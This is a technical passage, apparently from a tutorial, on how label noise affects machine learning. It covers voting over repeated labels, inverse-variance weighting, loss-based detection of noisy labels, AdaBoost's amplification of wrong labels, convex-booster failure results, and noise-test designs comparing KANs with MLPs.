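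Voting adds a further loss where classes overlap. Suppose about half the examples of some kind are positive, and we want to estimate the exact share from labels with a 30% error rate. Each noisy label carries as much information as (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 0.16 clean labels, so five examples with one label each are worth 0.80 clean labels. A majority vote over five labels for one example has a 16% error rate and is worth only 0.45. Even a vote that was always right would be worth only one clean label.

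If a model cannot average over examples, repeating labels helps more than adding singly labelled examples. Away from a class boundary, a nearest-neighbour classifier has the same error rate as its labels, however many examples it has. If 30% of labels are wrong, taking a majority vote of five labels per example would reduce the classifier's error from 30% to 16%, while using five times as many singly labelled examples would leave it at 30%.

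They are also useful when examples are expensive, as with medical scans. Suppose an example costs as much as C labels, and let τ² be the real variation among examples with the same inputs, which extra labels cannot reduce. When one estimates an average, the variance for a fixed budget is proportional to

(τ² + σ²/r)(C + r)

The variance is smallest at r = √(Cσ²/τ²). If σ² and τ² are equal and a scan costs as much as nine labels, the best choice is three labels per scan, which makes the variance 20% lower than with one label per scan. If a scan instead costs as much as one label, the best choice is one label per scan.

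### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging can make systematic errors more consistent. In the earlier example of unequal flip rates, 75% of cases at one input were truly positive, but only 45% were labelled positive. A vote of five neighbours predicts the positive class about 41% of the time, by chance. A vote of 101 neighbours has less variance, but it predicts the positive class only 16% of the time, so it is wrong more often.

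Repeated labels also fail to correct errors that the labelers share. If all the clinicians in a hospital over-record diabetes in heavy patients, combining five diagnoses per patient will reproduce that error more reliably than using one. A second opinion helps correct this error only if it comes from someone who doesn't share the habit or is based on a different kind of evidence, such as a blood test.

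Averaging models also leaves attenuation unchanged, because noisy inputs flatten every model in the same way. Averaging repeated measurements of each input before training reduces attenuation.

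## Weighting examples, and why boosting can amplify noise

A plain average is the best way to combine labels only if they are all equally reliable. Otherwise, the more reliable labels should count for more. Weighting works well when the weights come from outside knowledge of the noise, but weights that depend on the labels themselves can amplify the noise.

### Weights from known noise levels

Suppose two independent readings of the same quantity have noise variances σ₁² and σ₂². An average that gives the first reading weight s and the second 1 − s has variance

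s²σ₁² + (1 − s)²σ₂²

The variance of the weighted average is smallest when sσ₁² = (1 − s)σ₂², so each reading's weight should be proportional to 1/σ². This rule is called inverse-variance weighting, and it gives a variance of 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.6, the variances are 0.09 and 0.36, and the better reading gets 80% of the weight. The weighted average has a variance of 0.072. A plain average has a variance of 0.1125, which is worse than using the better reading alone.

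Weighted least squares multiplies each squared gap (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² by 1/σᵢ². Suppose that in the sine example two meters took alternate readings, one with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with 0.6. The table gives the clean error of the three-parameter fit.

| Use of the 100 labels | Clean error |
|---|---|
| All labels with equal weight | 0.0068 |
| Only the 50 labels from the better meter | 0.0054 |
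| All labels, inverse-variance weights | 0.0043 |

Equal weights work better than discarding the worse meter's labels only if that meter's variance is less than three times the other's. The weights can be approximate. The true ratio of the variances is 4, and the clean error rises only to 0.0048 if we assume a ratio of 2 and to 0.0045 if we assume 8.

Weights chosen without looking at the labels do not bias such a fit, because each label is still right on average. The fit can be biased if a label's own error affects its weight. In a photon counter, for example, the noise variance equals the average count, so each reading might be weighted by 1/count to approximate the inverse variance. This gives more weight to readings that happen to be low, and a true average of 100 comes out as about 99.

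### Taking more readings where the noise is worst

Someone who can still take measurements has another option. Nakatsukasa and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Function Approximation Under Heteroskedastic Noise*, approximate a function between −1 and 1 from a fixed budget of N noisy readings. They want the largest error anywhere to be small, rather than the average error. Their method, HeteroChebtrunc, has four steps:

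1. Choose about √N points, spaced more closely towards the ends of the interval.
2. Spend a tenth of the budget on equal numbers of readings at every point, and estimate the noise variance at each.
3. Distribute the remaining readings so that each point's total is roughly proportional to its variance. The averages at the points then have about the same noise.
4. Pass a polynomial through the averages and drop its high-degree terms, which contain mostly noise.

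An earlier method, NoisyChebtrunc, takes one reading at each of about N points, and its largest error is proportional to the highest noise level. HeteroChebtrunc's error is proportional to the root-mean-square noise level, which is much lower than the highest level if only a small region is noisy.

One test used the target 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth bump. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 between 0 and 0.1 and 0.00001 elsewhere. With more than 1,000 readings, the method's largest error was close to a tenth of NoisyChebtrunc's. The formula predicts a roughly fivefold reduction, because about 3% of the points lie in the noisy stretch. When half the interval was noisy, a version of the method that was given the noise levels cut the error by about 30%, as predicted.

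NoisyChebtrunc ignores differences in noise, so it is a weak baseline here. Inverse-variance weighting should also do well on this target, because a polynomial fitted to the accurate readings on both sides of a short noisy region can estimate the values inside it. Extra readings are more valuable if the target might change unexpectedly within the noisy region.

### Weights based on the training loss

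Usually nobody knows in advance which labels are unreliable, so many methods estimate it during training. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, which means that a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several ways of using this:

- Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from.
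- DivideMix splits the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and treats the second group as unlabelled.
- AUM compares the network's score for the recorded class with its highest score for any other class, and averages the difference over the whole of training.
- Confident Learning usually takes predictions from models that were not trained on the example, and compares them with the typical confidence for each class.

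In their benchmark, the researchers had each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, then counted the wrong labels it missed. No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged each class's predicted probability over all of training, then compared the average for the recorded class with the highest average among the other classes. Predictions from models that hadn't been trained on the example were not consistently better.

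With this budget, a method flags one correct label for every wrong label it misses. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the method misses a quarter of them, it also flags 500 correct ones. Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert relabels everything flagged, so a false alarm wastes only the expert's time. If the flagged examples are thrown away instead, each false alarm removes a correctly labeled example from the training data.

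Discarding examples with high loss also removes some correct ones, mostly hard examples that lie near a class boundary or belong to a rare kind. Where classes overlap, losing them distorts the predicted probabilities. For example, if 70% of cases at some input are truly positive, the correct negative labels there have a higher loss than the positive ones. A model trained without those negatives learns a probability of 1 instead of 0.7.

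Results collected in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) suggest that discarding examples can reduce accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which people mislabelled 40% of the images, ordinary cross-entropy training reached 47.8% accuracy. Co-teaching, which discards high-loss examples, reached 40.5%, while DivideMix, which still learns from the images whose labels it classifies as unreliable, reached 55.2%. Co-teaching did help on a version of CIFAR-10 with fewer human errors (9%), where it reached 89.9%, compared with 88.8% for cross-entropy.

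Label errors that follow a pattern are harder to detect by their loss than random ones. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix scored 74.2% with 50% symmetric noise, but 52.3% with 40% noise that always changed a class's labels to the same wrong class. When many examples share an error, as with over-recorded diabetes, the wrong labels may have a lower loss than the correct ones.

Some methods also replace a suspicious label with the model's prediction. Usually the recorded label gets a weight λ and the prediction gets 1 − λ, so trusting the label less means trusting the model more. But the model learned from the same labels, so its predictions can repeat their errors. Fan and Li examined the CIFAR-100 images whose human labels looked most trustworthy by the usual loss-based score. The network's replacement label matched the recorded one 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

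TRACE scores an example's label and its replacement separately. If the label's score is 0.2 and the replacement's is 0.3, the label gets weight 0.2 and the replacement gets (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The example's total weight in training is only 0.44, because neither source is trustworthy. Adding TRACE to existing methods raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points on average with artificial noise, and by 0.5 to 0.6 with human errors.

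### Why weights fade in a network that interpolates

Weighting examples can make almost no difference to what a flexible network finally learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights changed what deep networks learned early in training, but that this effect shrank as training continued when the network could separate the training classes.

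With squared loss, an interpolating model has zero loss on every example, so its weighted total loss is also zero. The same model therefore minimizes the total whatever the weights are.

With cross-entropy the loss never quite reaches zero, but the weights still fade. Take the exponential loss e^(−margin), which cross-entropy closely resembles once predictions are confident. The margin is the model's score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 with weight 10 and one negative example at x = −1 with weight 1. If the score is ax + b, the total loss is

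10e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For any a, the best b is ½ log 10 = 1.15, so the boundary between the classes lies at x = −1.15/a. Training keeps increasing a, because greater confidence lowers the loss. The boundary moves from −0.58 when a = 2 to −0.06 when a = 20, and it approaches 0, where it would be without any weights.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect by the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes plots in which decision boundaries learned with different weights start apart and end up close together.

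A different loss can prevent this. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their effect in linear classifiers if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, and reports similar behaviour in networks. With a loss of 1/margin, the boundary in the example stays at −0.52 however large a becomes.

These studies were mainly about groups that are over- or under-represented in the data, but the result matters for noise too. A suspicious label with a weight of 0.1 has a tenth of its usual influence on each training update. A flexible network can still memorize it, but more slowly, unless the weight is zero. Partial weights therefore work best with early stopping or a penalty on large network weights. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty partly restored the effect of weighting, as did batch normalization, which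 rescales the signals inside a network, but that dropout did not.

### How AdaBoost raises the weight of a wrong label

Boosting builds a model by adding simple models in sequence, each trained with more emphasis on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. High-loss examples therefore gain weight, which is useful if they are hard but correctly labeled and harmful if their labels are wrong.

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, is the best-known version. With labels of +1 and −1 and equal starting weights, each round has three steps:

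1. Fit a simple rule h to the weighted examples. Let e be the weighted share that it misclassifies.
2. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ log((1 − e)/e).
3. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by exp(α) and of every other example by exp(−α). Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The final prediction is the sign of F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …, and the weight of an example with label y is proportional to exp(−yF(x)).

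Before rescaling, the misclassified examples have a total weight of e · √((1 − e)/e) = √(e(1 − e)). The others have (1 − e) · √(e/(1 − e)), which is the same. So the examples a rule misclassifies hold exactly half the weight in the next round, even if there is only one.

In the classification version of the sine example, suppose 99 labels are correct and the label at 0.255, near the top of the wave, is recorded as −1. Each rule predicts +1 on one arc of the circle and −1 on the rest. In each round, AdaBoost picks the rule with the lowest weighted error.

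| Round | Weight of the wrong label | Where the chosen rule predicts +1 | Rule's clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 to 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 to 0.25 | 25% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.26 to 0.5 | 26% |
| 4 | 15% | everywhere except around 0.255 | 51% |

The first rule is perfect, and boosting adds the other three only because of one wrong label. After the fourth round, the combined vote reproduces all 100 labels, including the wrong one. The damage is still small because these rules can isolate a single point, so the vote is wrong only in a narrow strip around it. Rules that cannot isolate the point would have to change predictions elsewhere to fit its label.

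### Dietterich's comparison

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared AdaBoost with bagging and with randomization, which picks each split at random from the 20 best. On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse. Bagging was better on 11 and randomization on 14.

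Dietterich then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to a random wrong class in nine of the datasets. Each entry in the table gives the number of significant wins, losses and ties for the method named first.

| Comparison | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost against a single tree | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–6–0 |
| Bagging against a single tree | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 7–0–2 |
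| Randomization against a single tree | 5–0–4 | 5–2–2 | 4–1–4 | 5–2–2 |
| Bagging against AdaBoost | 0–5–4 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 |
| Randomization against bagging | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 1–6–2 | 0–2–7 |

With only 5% noise, AdaBoost lost its lead over bagging. The exact counts call for some caution because Dietterich chose datasets on which at least two of the methods had differed, and he warned that the significance test detects too many differences. The test labels were also noisy, but random errors in them should not favour one method over another.

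AdaBoost went wrong by giving too much weight to mislabeled examples. In one dataset, 560 of the 2,800 training examples had a corrupted label, and AdaBoost soon gave this fifth of the data half of the total weight, so a corrupted example had on average four times the weight of a correct one. The individual trees had error rates near 45%, little better than guessing.

The way AdaBoost updates weights may explain why the corrupted examples' share of the weight settled at one half. AdaBoost keeps shifting weight until no available tree does much better than chance on the weighted data. A tree that had learned the true pattern would misclassify only the corrupted examples, so it would do no better than chance once those examples held half the weight.

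Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that bagging copes better than randomization because each resample leaves out some of the wrong labels. Randomization trains every tree on all the data, including all the wrong labels.

### Long and Servedio's four points

One remedy is to limit the weights, which LogitBoost does by replacing AdaBoost's exponential loss with the logistic loss. Freund (2009) explains in *A more robust boosting algorithm* that no example's weight can then exceed 1 before rescaling. An example with a margin of −5 has 403 times the weight of one with a margin of 1 under AdaBoost, but 3.7 times the weight under LogitBoost.

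This helps, but Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved it is not enough. Their result covers boosters that minimize a convex loss of the margin, which includes AdaBoost and LogitBoost in slightly idealized form. With a convex loss, the booster never reduces an example's weight as its prediction for that example gets worse. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and ½, they constructed a tiny dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise, but random label flips at that rate reduce its accuracy to 50%.

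The dataset has four examples, all with the true label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The model is a linear separator, which predicts the sign of F = ax₁ + bx₂. With b = 0 and any positive a, it classifies all four correctly. Without noise, increasing a drives the loss towards zero.

Now flip each label with probability η. The average loss at a point with score F becomes

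(1 − η)φ(F) + ηφ(−F)

where φ is the loss as a function of the margin. For the exponential loss and η = 0.1, this is smallest at F = ½ log 9 = 1.10 and rises steeply beyond it, because the flipped copies become very expensive. The point (1, 0) has a score of exactly a, so a has to stay near 1.1.

With γ = 0.02, the first coordinate then adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other three examples. The model can change those scores further only through b. Raising b by 1 adds 5γ to the score at (γ, 5γ) and subtracts γ from each of the two scores at (γ, −γ), a net gain of 3γ. For scores near zero, any smooth loss is almost a straight line, so the total loss depends on this net gain and not on the number of correct signs. The best b is therefore large, and the two examples at (γ, −γ) are misclassified.

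| Separator (a, b) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (γ, −γ), twice | Score at (γ, 5γ) | Average loss | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.18, 0) | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.887 | none |
| (1.17, 5.16), the minimum | 1.17 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 2 of 4 |

Every separator that classifies all four examples correctly has an average loss of at least 0.874. The separator that minimizes the logistic loss misclassifies the same two examples, even though this loss limits the weight on each example.

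Early stopping doesn't help. Long and Servedio rotate the points so that the bad solution lies along one coordinate, and the booster reaches it in the first round. A fixed limit on the total size of the votes fails on a similar dataset because it keeps the scores small, and the loss is nearly linear for small scores.

They also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and 10% noise. A simple majority vote of the features always gives the true class, yet AdaBoost had an average training error of 33% and LogitBoost 30%. Freund points out that this is underfitting. The boosters could not fit even the correct labels, so the problem was not that they memorized wrong ones, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

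### Is the loss or the model to blame?

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the linear model causes the failure in Long and Servedio's example, whereas many later papers had concluded that convex losses in general fail under noise. At each of Long and Servedio's points, most labels are still positive after the noise, so a model that could set its prediction at each point separately would classify every point correctly with the same convex loss. The linear separator fails because changing its score at one point also changes its scores at the others.

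ModaBoost is a booster built to demonstrate this. In each round, it picks a region of the input space, fits a simple rule there and adds the rule's vote within that region only. If the region is always the whole space, the result is a linear separator. If it is one leaf of a growing tree, the result is a decision tree. Other choices give nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The experiments used the four points with several noise levels and four losses. When γ was small, the linear version of the algorithm fell to 50% accuracy on the clean labels within a few rounds. The tree and nearest-neighbour versions found the best possible prediction every time.

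This dataset is easy for a tree because every true label is positive, so the tree can predict +1 everywhere. A linear separator with a constant term could do the same. A fairer dataset adds a mirror image of each point with a negative label. By symmetry, the best constant term is then zero, so the linear separator still fails, while a tree needs only one split, at x₁ = 0. The argument of Mansour and colleagues therefore also holds on this harder dataset.

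The two papers are consistent. Long and Servedio had already noted that their result depends on linear combinations of the rules, and that some boosters of a different design tolerate random noise. Mansour and colleagues accept the theorem and extend it to losses that treat the two classes differently. They add that anyone who needs a linear model, for example because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up the convex loss.

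Their analysis assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it does not address overfitting, which a richer model can make worse. Freund tested three boosters on data with 20 features and 10% label noise, using either one-split or two-level trees. The two-level trees raised AdaBoost's error on noisy test labels from 19.3% to 21.4% and LogitBoost's from 15.9% to 18.7%. The true class depended on a sum of features, which one-split trees can approximate well, so the extra flexibility mostly helped to fit noise.

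### Boosters that give up on examples

The alternative is to keep the simple model and change the loss. In Freund's RobustBoost, the weight of an example rises as its margin falls below zero but declines if the margin becomes very negative. This reduces the influence of examples that the booster is unlikely ever to classify correctly. Such a loss is not convex, so the theorem does not apply. On Long and Servedio's 21-feature problem with 10% noise, AdaBoost had a clean error of 24.3%, LogitBoost 22.6% and RobustBoost 5.5%. RobustBoost's error was 0.9% when it was also set to target a small safety margin.

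Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund repeated the test at higher noise rates in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) and added BrownBoost, an earlier booster of the same kind. LogLossBoost is their version of LogitBoost with one-split trees. The table shows the error on clean test labels.

| Label noise | AdaBoost | LogLossBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
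| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

Long and Servedio designed this problem to defeat convex boosters, and the differences between methods were smaller on real data. On satellite images with 20% noise, AdaBoost had an AUC of 96.8%, BrownBoost 97.5% and RobustBoost 97.2%. Without noise, AdaBoost had the highest AUC at 98.3%, compared with 97.7% for BrownBoost and 97.6% for RobustBoost. Giving up on examples hurts performance when the labels are right, as it also does in methods that discard high-loss examples.

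These boosters also need a rough estimate of how many examples to give up on. With 10% noise, setting the target error to 8% left both with a clean training error of 40%. Setting it to 12% reduced the error to 14% for BrownBoost and to zero for RobustBoost. Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore obtained the results in the table by starting with a target of zero and raising it whenever training got stuck.

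*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) presents a boosting method with theoretical guarantees under label noise. In its experiments, the method's accuracy was close to AdaBoost's on clean labels and fell only mildly with 10% or 20% label noise.

### What this means for today's boosted trees

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the most widely used boosting programs, fit each new tree to the gradient of the loss. When the outcome is yes-or-no and the loss is cross-entropy, that gradient is the gap between the label and the predicted probability, so it never exceeds 1. A mislabeled example therefore cannot gain weight exponentially as it does in AdaBoost.

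Wrong labels can still dominate in relative terms. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 for every example. The gap between the label and the predicted probability is 0.99 for each wrong label and 0.01 for each correct one, so the wrong labels account for half of the total pull on the next tree. *ITBoost* (2026) similarly argues that all these programs are driven by the size of the gradient and are therefore vulnerable to label noise.

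How much harm this does depends on the size of the leaves. With 20% symmetric noise, once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the gaps between labels and predictions in a large leaf average about zero, leaving nothing more to fit. Only leaves small enough to single out wrong labels still have a large average gap. Larger leaves, fewer trees and a smaller step per tree should therefore protect against random noise, much as early stopping does in a network.

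The trap that Long and Servedio found is less of a threat to trees with several splits, because they can change predictions in one region without changing them everywhere. But on yes-or-no features, a sum of single-split trees is a linear separator with a constant term, and LogLossBoost's 22–24% error in the table above shows that the trap still affects such separators.

Results on real tabular data suggest that the choice of loss function matters less than the long debate about convexity implies. In the Fault Lines benchmark, random label noise reduced CatBoost's accuracy only slightly more than that of Robust GBDT, which uses a non-convex loss. That comparison does not cover systematic errors.

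For numerical labels the loss matters more, because a few very wrong labels can dominate squared loss. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) adds losses that limit the influence of such labels to XGBoost, and reports much better resistance to outliers while keeping XGBoost's usual speed. In exploratory tests, LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost even with the robust losses, so a loss that works in one program may not work in another.

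## Testing a learning algorithm on a simple function with added noise

One can test directly how an algorithm handles noise by generating data from a known function, adding noise and comparing the fit with the function. Ting's y = 2x test, Nikolaou's comparison of five interpolating learners and Long and Servedio's four-point example all use this method. Such tests are easy to run, but small mistakes in the design can reverse the result.

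### The procedure

1. Choose a target function f and the inputs. Calculate the standard deviation of f over those inputs, which measures the strength of the signal.
2. Choose one kind of noise and at least four levels of it, including zero. For numerical labels, express each level as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation.
3. Draw the noise and give every learner the same noisy data. Keep the true inputs the same from draw to draw.
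4. Let each learner choose its settings from noisy data only, with the same number of attempts.
5. Score the fits against f, at inputs that were not in the training set.
6. Repeat with many fresh noise draws, and split the error into bias and variance.
7. Switch one feature of the algorithm on or off, and run everything again.

Because the inputs stay fixed, a learner with no randomness of its own has zero variance when there is no noise, and any variance at other noise levels comes from the noise. A neural network's fit also depends on its random starting weights, so measuring how much of the variance comes from the weights requires several fits to the same noisy labels.

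For the split in step 6, let g₁, …, g_R be the fits from R noise draws, ḡ their average and s² their sample variance at one input, with R − 1 in the denominator. The estimates at that input are

variance = s²

bias = (ḡ − f)² − s²/R

The correction s²/R is needed because an average of only R fits still contains noise. In the sine example, an interpolating model has a variance of 0.09, so with ten draws and no correction it would appear to have a bias of 0.009, more than the total clean error of an average over 18 neighbours.

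A single draw can give a very misleading estimate of the average error. The three-parameter fit to the sine example has an average clean error of 0.0027, but the error falls below 0.0003 or above 0.0070 in about a tenth of draws. Averaging over 200 draws reduces the uncertainty in the estimate to about 6% of the mean.

### Targets that stress different things

Averaging over wide regions works well when the target is smooth but poorly when it has a step. The next test replaces the sine wave with a target that jumps between −1 and +1 where the sine wave changes sign, keeping the same 100 inputs and noise standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives the exact clean error of four learners, averaged over the whole circle.

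| Learner | Sine wave | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter wave | 0.003 | 0.192 |
| Average of 18 neighbours | 0.007 | 0.126 |
| Average of 3 neighbours | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Straight lines between labels | 0.060 | 0.067 |

The three-parameter wave is the best learner on the sine and the worst on the step. On the step, averaging 18 neighbours does worse than even straight-line interpolation, which fits every label exactly. Anyone who tested only the sine would miss this and conclude that heavy smoothing is the right response to this much noise.

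A target function in which the inputs interact tests whether a learner can combine them. With the target sin(2πx₁) · sin(2πx₂), the average output is zero at any value of x₁, and likewise for x₂. A model that adds separate effects of the two inputs can therefore do no better than predict zero everywhere. A decision tree also has trouble at the start. No single split separates high outputs from low ones on average, so chance and noise largely determine the first split.

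Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* how much the choice of target function can matter even without noise. They compared Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) with ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on targets built from squared terms. KANs learn a separate curve for every connection, usually a spline, which is a smooth chain of polynomial pieces, while MLPs have fixed activation functions. Among moderately sized networks, KANs had a strong advantage when each term used a single input. The advantage shrank sharply when terms mixed several inputs, and among the smallest networks, MLPs usually did better on these mixed targets.

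*P1-KAN* (Warin, 2024) builds a KAN from straight line segments instead of smooth splines. This version was about as accurate as the original KAN on smooth functions and more accurate on irregular ones.

The fourth useful kind of target is a rule such as modular addition, where the answers for nearby inputs don't help predict the answer for a new one. Averaging over neighbours can't correct wrong labels in this case, so a model can overcome them only by finding the rule.

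### A complete design for the sine example

The signal sin(2πx) has a standard deviation of 0.71. A full test of label noise could use these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 50, 100 and 400 |
| Input positions | evenly spaced, then random |
| Noise standard deviation σ | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 (0%, 14%, 42% and 85% of the signal's) |
| Noise draws | 200 for each combination |
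| Labels for choosing settings | a fifth of the noisy training labels |
| Test inputs | 1,000 evenly spaced positions, scored against the true sine |

This makes 4,800 fits per learner. The random positions matter because an evenly spaced grid can make an interpolating network look safer than it is, as Joshi and colleagues proved. A second run would add noise to the inputs instead of the labels, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. A third would use the classification version and flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels.

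The next table is for clean error with 100 evenly spaced inputs. The first five rows come from theory and serve as a check on the code, and the rest come from the experiment. Two more tables with the same layout would hold the bias and the variance.

| Learner | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with 3 parameters | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.011 |
| Waves with 11 parameters | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0099 | 0.040 |
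| Average of 18 neighbours | 0.0015 | 0.0021 | 0.0065 | 0.022 |
| Fully grown tree | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.0902 | 0.360 |
| Bagged fully grown trees | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.17 |
| Neighbours, k chosen on noisy labels | | | | |
| Network, trained to the end | | | | |
| Network, early stopping | | | | |
| Network, weight penalty | | | | |
| Network, both | | | | |

With one input, a fully grown tree copies the nearest label, so both tree rows follow from the earlier results for the nearest-neighbour rule.

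If a learner's predictions are fixed weighted sums of the labels, its error against the noise-free function increases linearly with the noise variance σ². The error at zero noise is the bias, and the slope is the share of the noise variance that reaches the predictions. If the plot is curved, the learner is adapting to the noise, for example by choosing a larger k in k-nearest neighbors.

The ranking of two algorithms can change with the noise level, so testing at one level is not enough. The 11-parameter fit does better than the 18-neighbour average at σ = 0.1 but worse at σ = 0.3, and the order changes at about σ = 0.17.

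Scoring the same fits on noisy test labels would hide most of these differences. At σ = 0.3, the 18-neighbour average has 2.4 times the clean error of the three-parameter wave, but its error on noisy labels would be only 4% higher.

The last four rows test early stopping and the weight penalty separately and together, because one feature's effect can depend on another. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three features of these networks, with ten random starts each. One feature was a set of gates that remove unneeded connections during training. In tests on ten simple formulas, the gates alone made the networks smaller but less accurate on every formula. Together with a mechanism for choosing the network's depth, they generally made the networks both smaller and more accurate. Someone who only added one feature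 at a time to the basic network would have rejected the gates. The paper added no noise to the formulas, but the same design works with noisy data.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on noisy functions

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) came out in 2024 with a reputation for fitting formulas very accurately. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise* (2024; ICASSP 2025), Shen, Zeng and colleagues trained KANs on 3,000 examples of known functions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the training labels. The errors in the table are root-mean-square values.

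| Target | Error after clean training | Error after noisy training | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | 0.0055 | 0.0320 | 21.5 dB |
| xy | 0.0013 | 0.0316 | 4.7 dB |
| A nested function of four inputs | 0.0042 | 0.0339 | 18.7 dB |

The test labels must have been clean, since noisy ones would have pushed every error above 0.2. The error rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, and Shen and colleagues concluded that even a little noise severely degrades KANs. But these increases are relative to an almost perfect fit, so even a small error would look large.

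The added error was small, however, compared with the noise itself. For the first two targets, noise raised the mean squared error by about 0.001, which is 2.5% of the noise variance of 0.04, so the networks removed more than 97% of the noise. Least squares with about 75 free parameters would let through the same share. For the third target, the equivalent number of parameters is about 85. These numbers are unremarkable for networks with 15 and 11 learned curves, each with several adjustable coefficients.

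The damage to a KAN comes from the part of the noise that its smooth curves can follow. A finer spline grid lets the curves follow more of the noise, and a coarser one reduces overfitting. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that KANs are vulnerable because smooth curves cannot represent a function with noise on it, but an inability to follow the noise would protect them.

The noise levels were not scaled to the signal. The ratio of signal power to noise power is 48 times as high for the first target as for xy, so the table cannot show which function is harder to learn from noisy data. The noise added almost the same squared error to both, as expected from the least-squares formula for networks of the same size. Relative to the variation in the target, though, the error is about four times as large for xy. The decibel figures also appear to count a function's average value as signal. By that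 measure, adding 100 to every label would make a dataset look far less noisy without making it easier to learn. Measuring the signal by the target's standard deviation avoids this problem.

When the number of training examples grew by a factor of r, the root-mean-square error fell roughly as r^(−1/2), as expected for any model with a fixed number of parameters and little bias. In one comparison, 25 times as much data should have divided the error by 5, and it divided the errors on the three targets by 6.3, 4.3 and 4.7.

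Shen and colleagues also tried smoothing the labels before training, by replacing each label with a weighted average of labels at nearby inputs. For the function xy, this helped only when the noise was stronger than the signal. With 25 times as much data, smoothing raised the error from 0.007 to 0.055, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias that smoothing adds.

These tests did not include an ordinary network, so they could not show that KANs are worse than other networks. The same group's follow-up, *KAN versus MLP on Irregular or Noisy Functions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compared KANs with ordinary networks, called MLPs, of nearly equal size (22 parameters against 24, 118 against 120, and 238 against 240). Without noise, KANs did better on smooth functions and MLPs did better on functions with kinks or jumps. KANs also did better on functions that shoot up or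 oscillate without limit near a point, although training them often took many times as long.

The results with noise are less clear. For smooth functions, Zeng and colleagues first write that KANs have the lower error at low noise and the higher error at high noise, but later that MLPs do better with minor noise and that KANs overtake them as the training set grows. Neither network reproduced the jumps when trained on noisy data. Noise hardly changed the results on functions with extreme behaviour near a point, and sometimes seemed to improve them. The networks evidently fitted those functions so poorly that the effect of noise was hidden. A function that a learning algorithm can't fit without noise is therefore a bad choice for a noise test.

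In *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (KANs), Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list KANs as equal to or better than multilayer perceptrons on noisy functions, and equal or worse on non-smooth ones. They also warn that studies designed to be fair often contradict one another, partly because the results depend on the type of curve in the KAN.

Unequal tuning can produce a large difference on its own. Sestak (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers*, trained networks to tell stars, galaxies and quasars apart, then added noise only to the inputs of the test examples. The experiment therefore measures robustness to noise during use rather than training, but the lesson about tuning applies to both.

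| Network | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KAN, with a penalty on its curves | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| MLP, no penalty | 96.7% | 76.6% |
| MLP, with weight decay | 95.3% | 86.2% |
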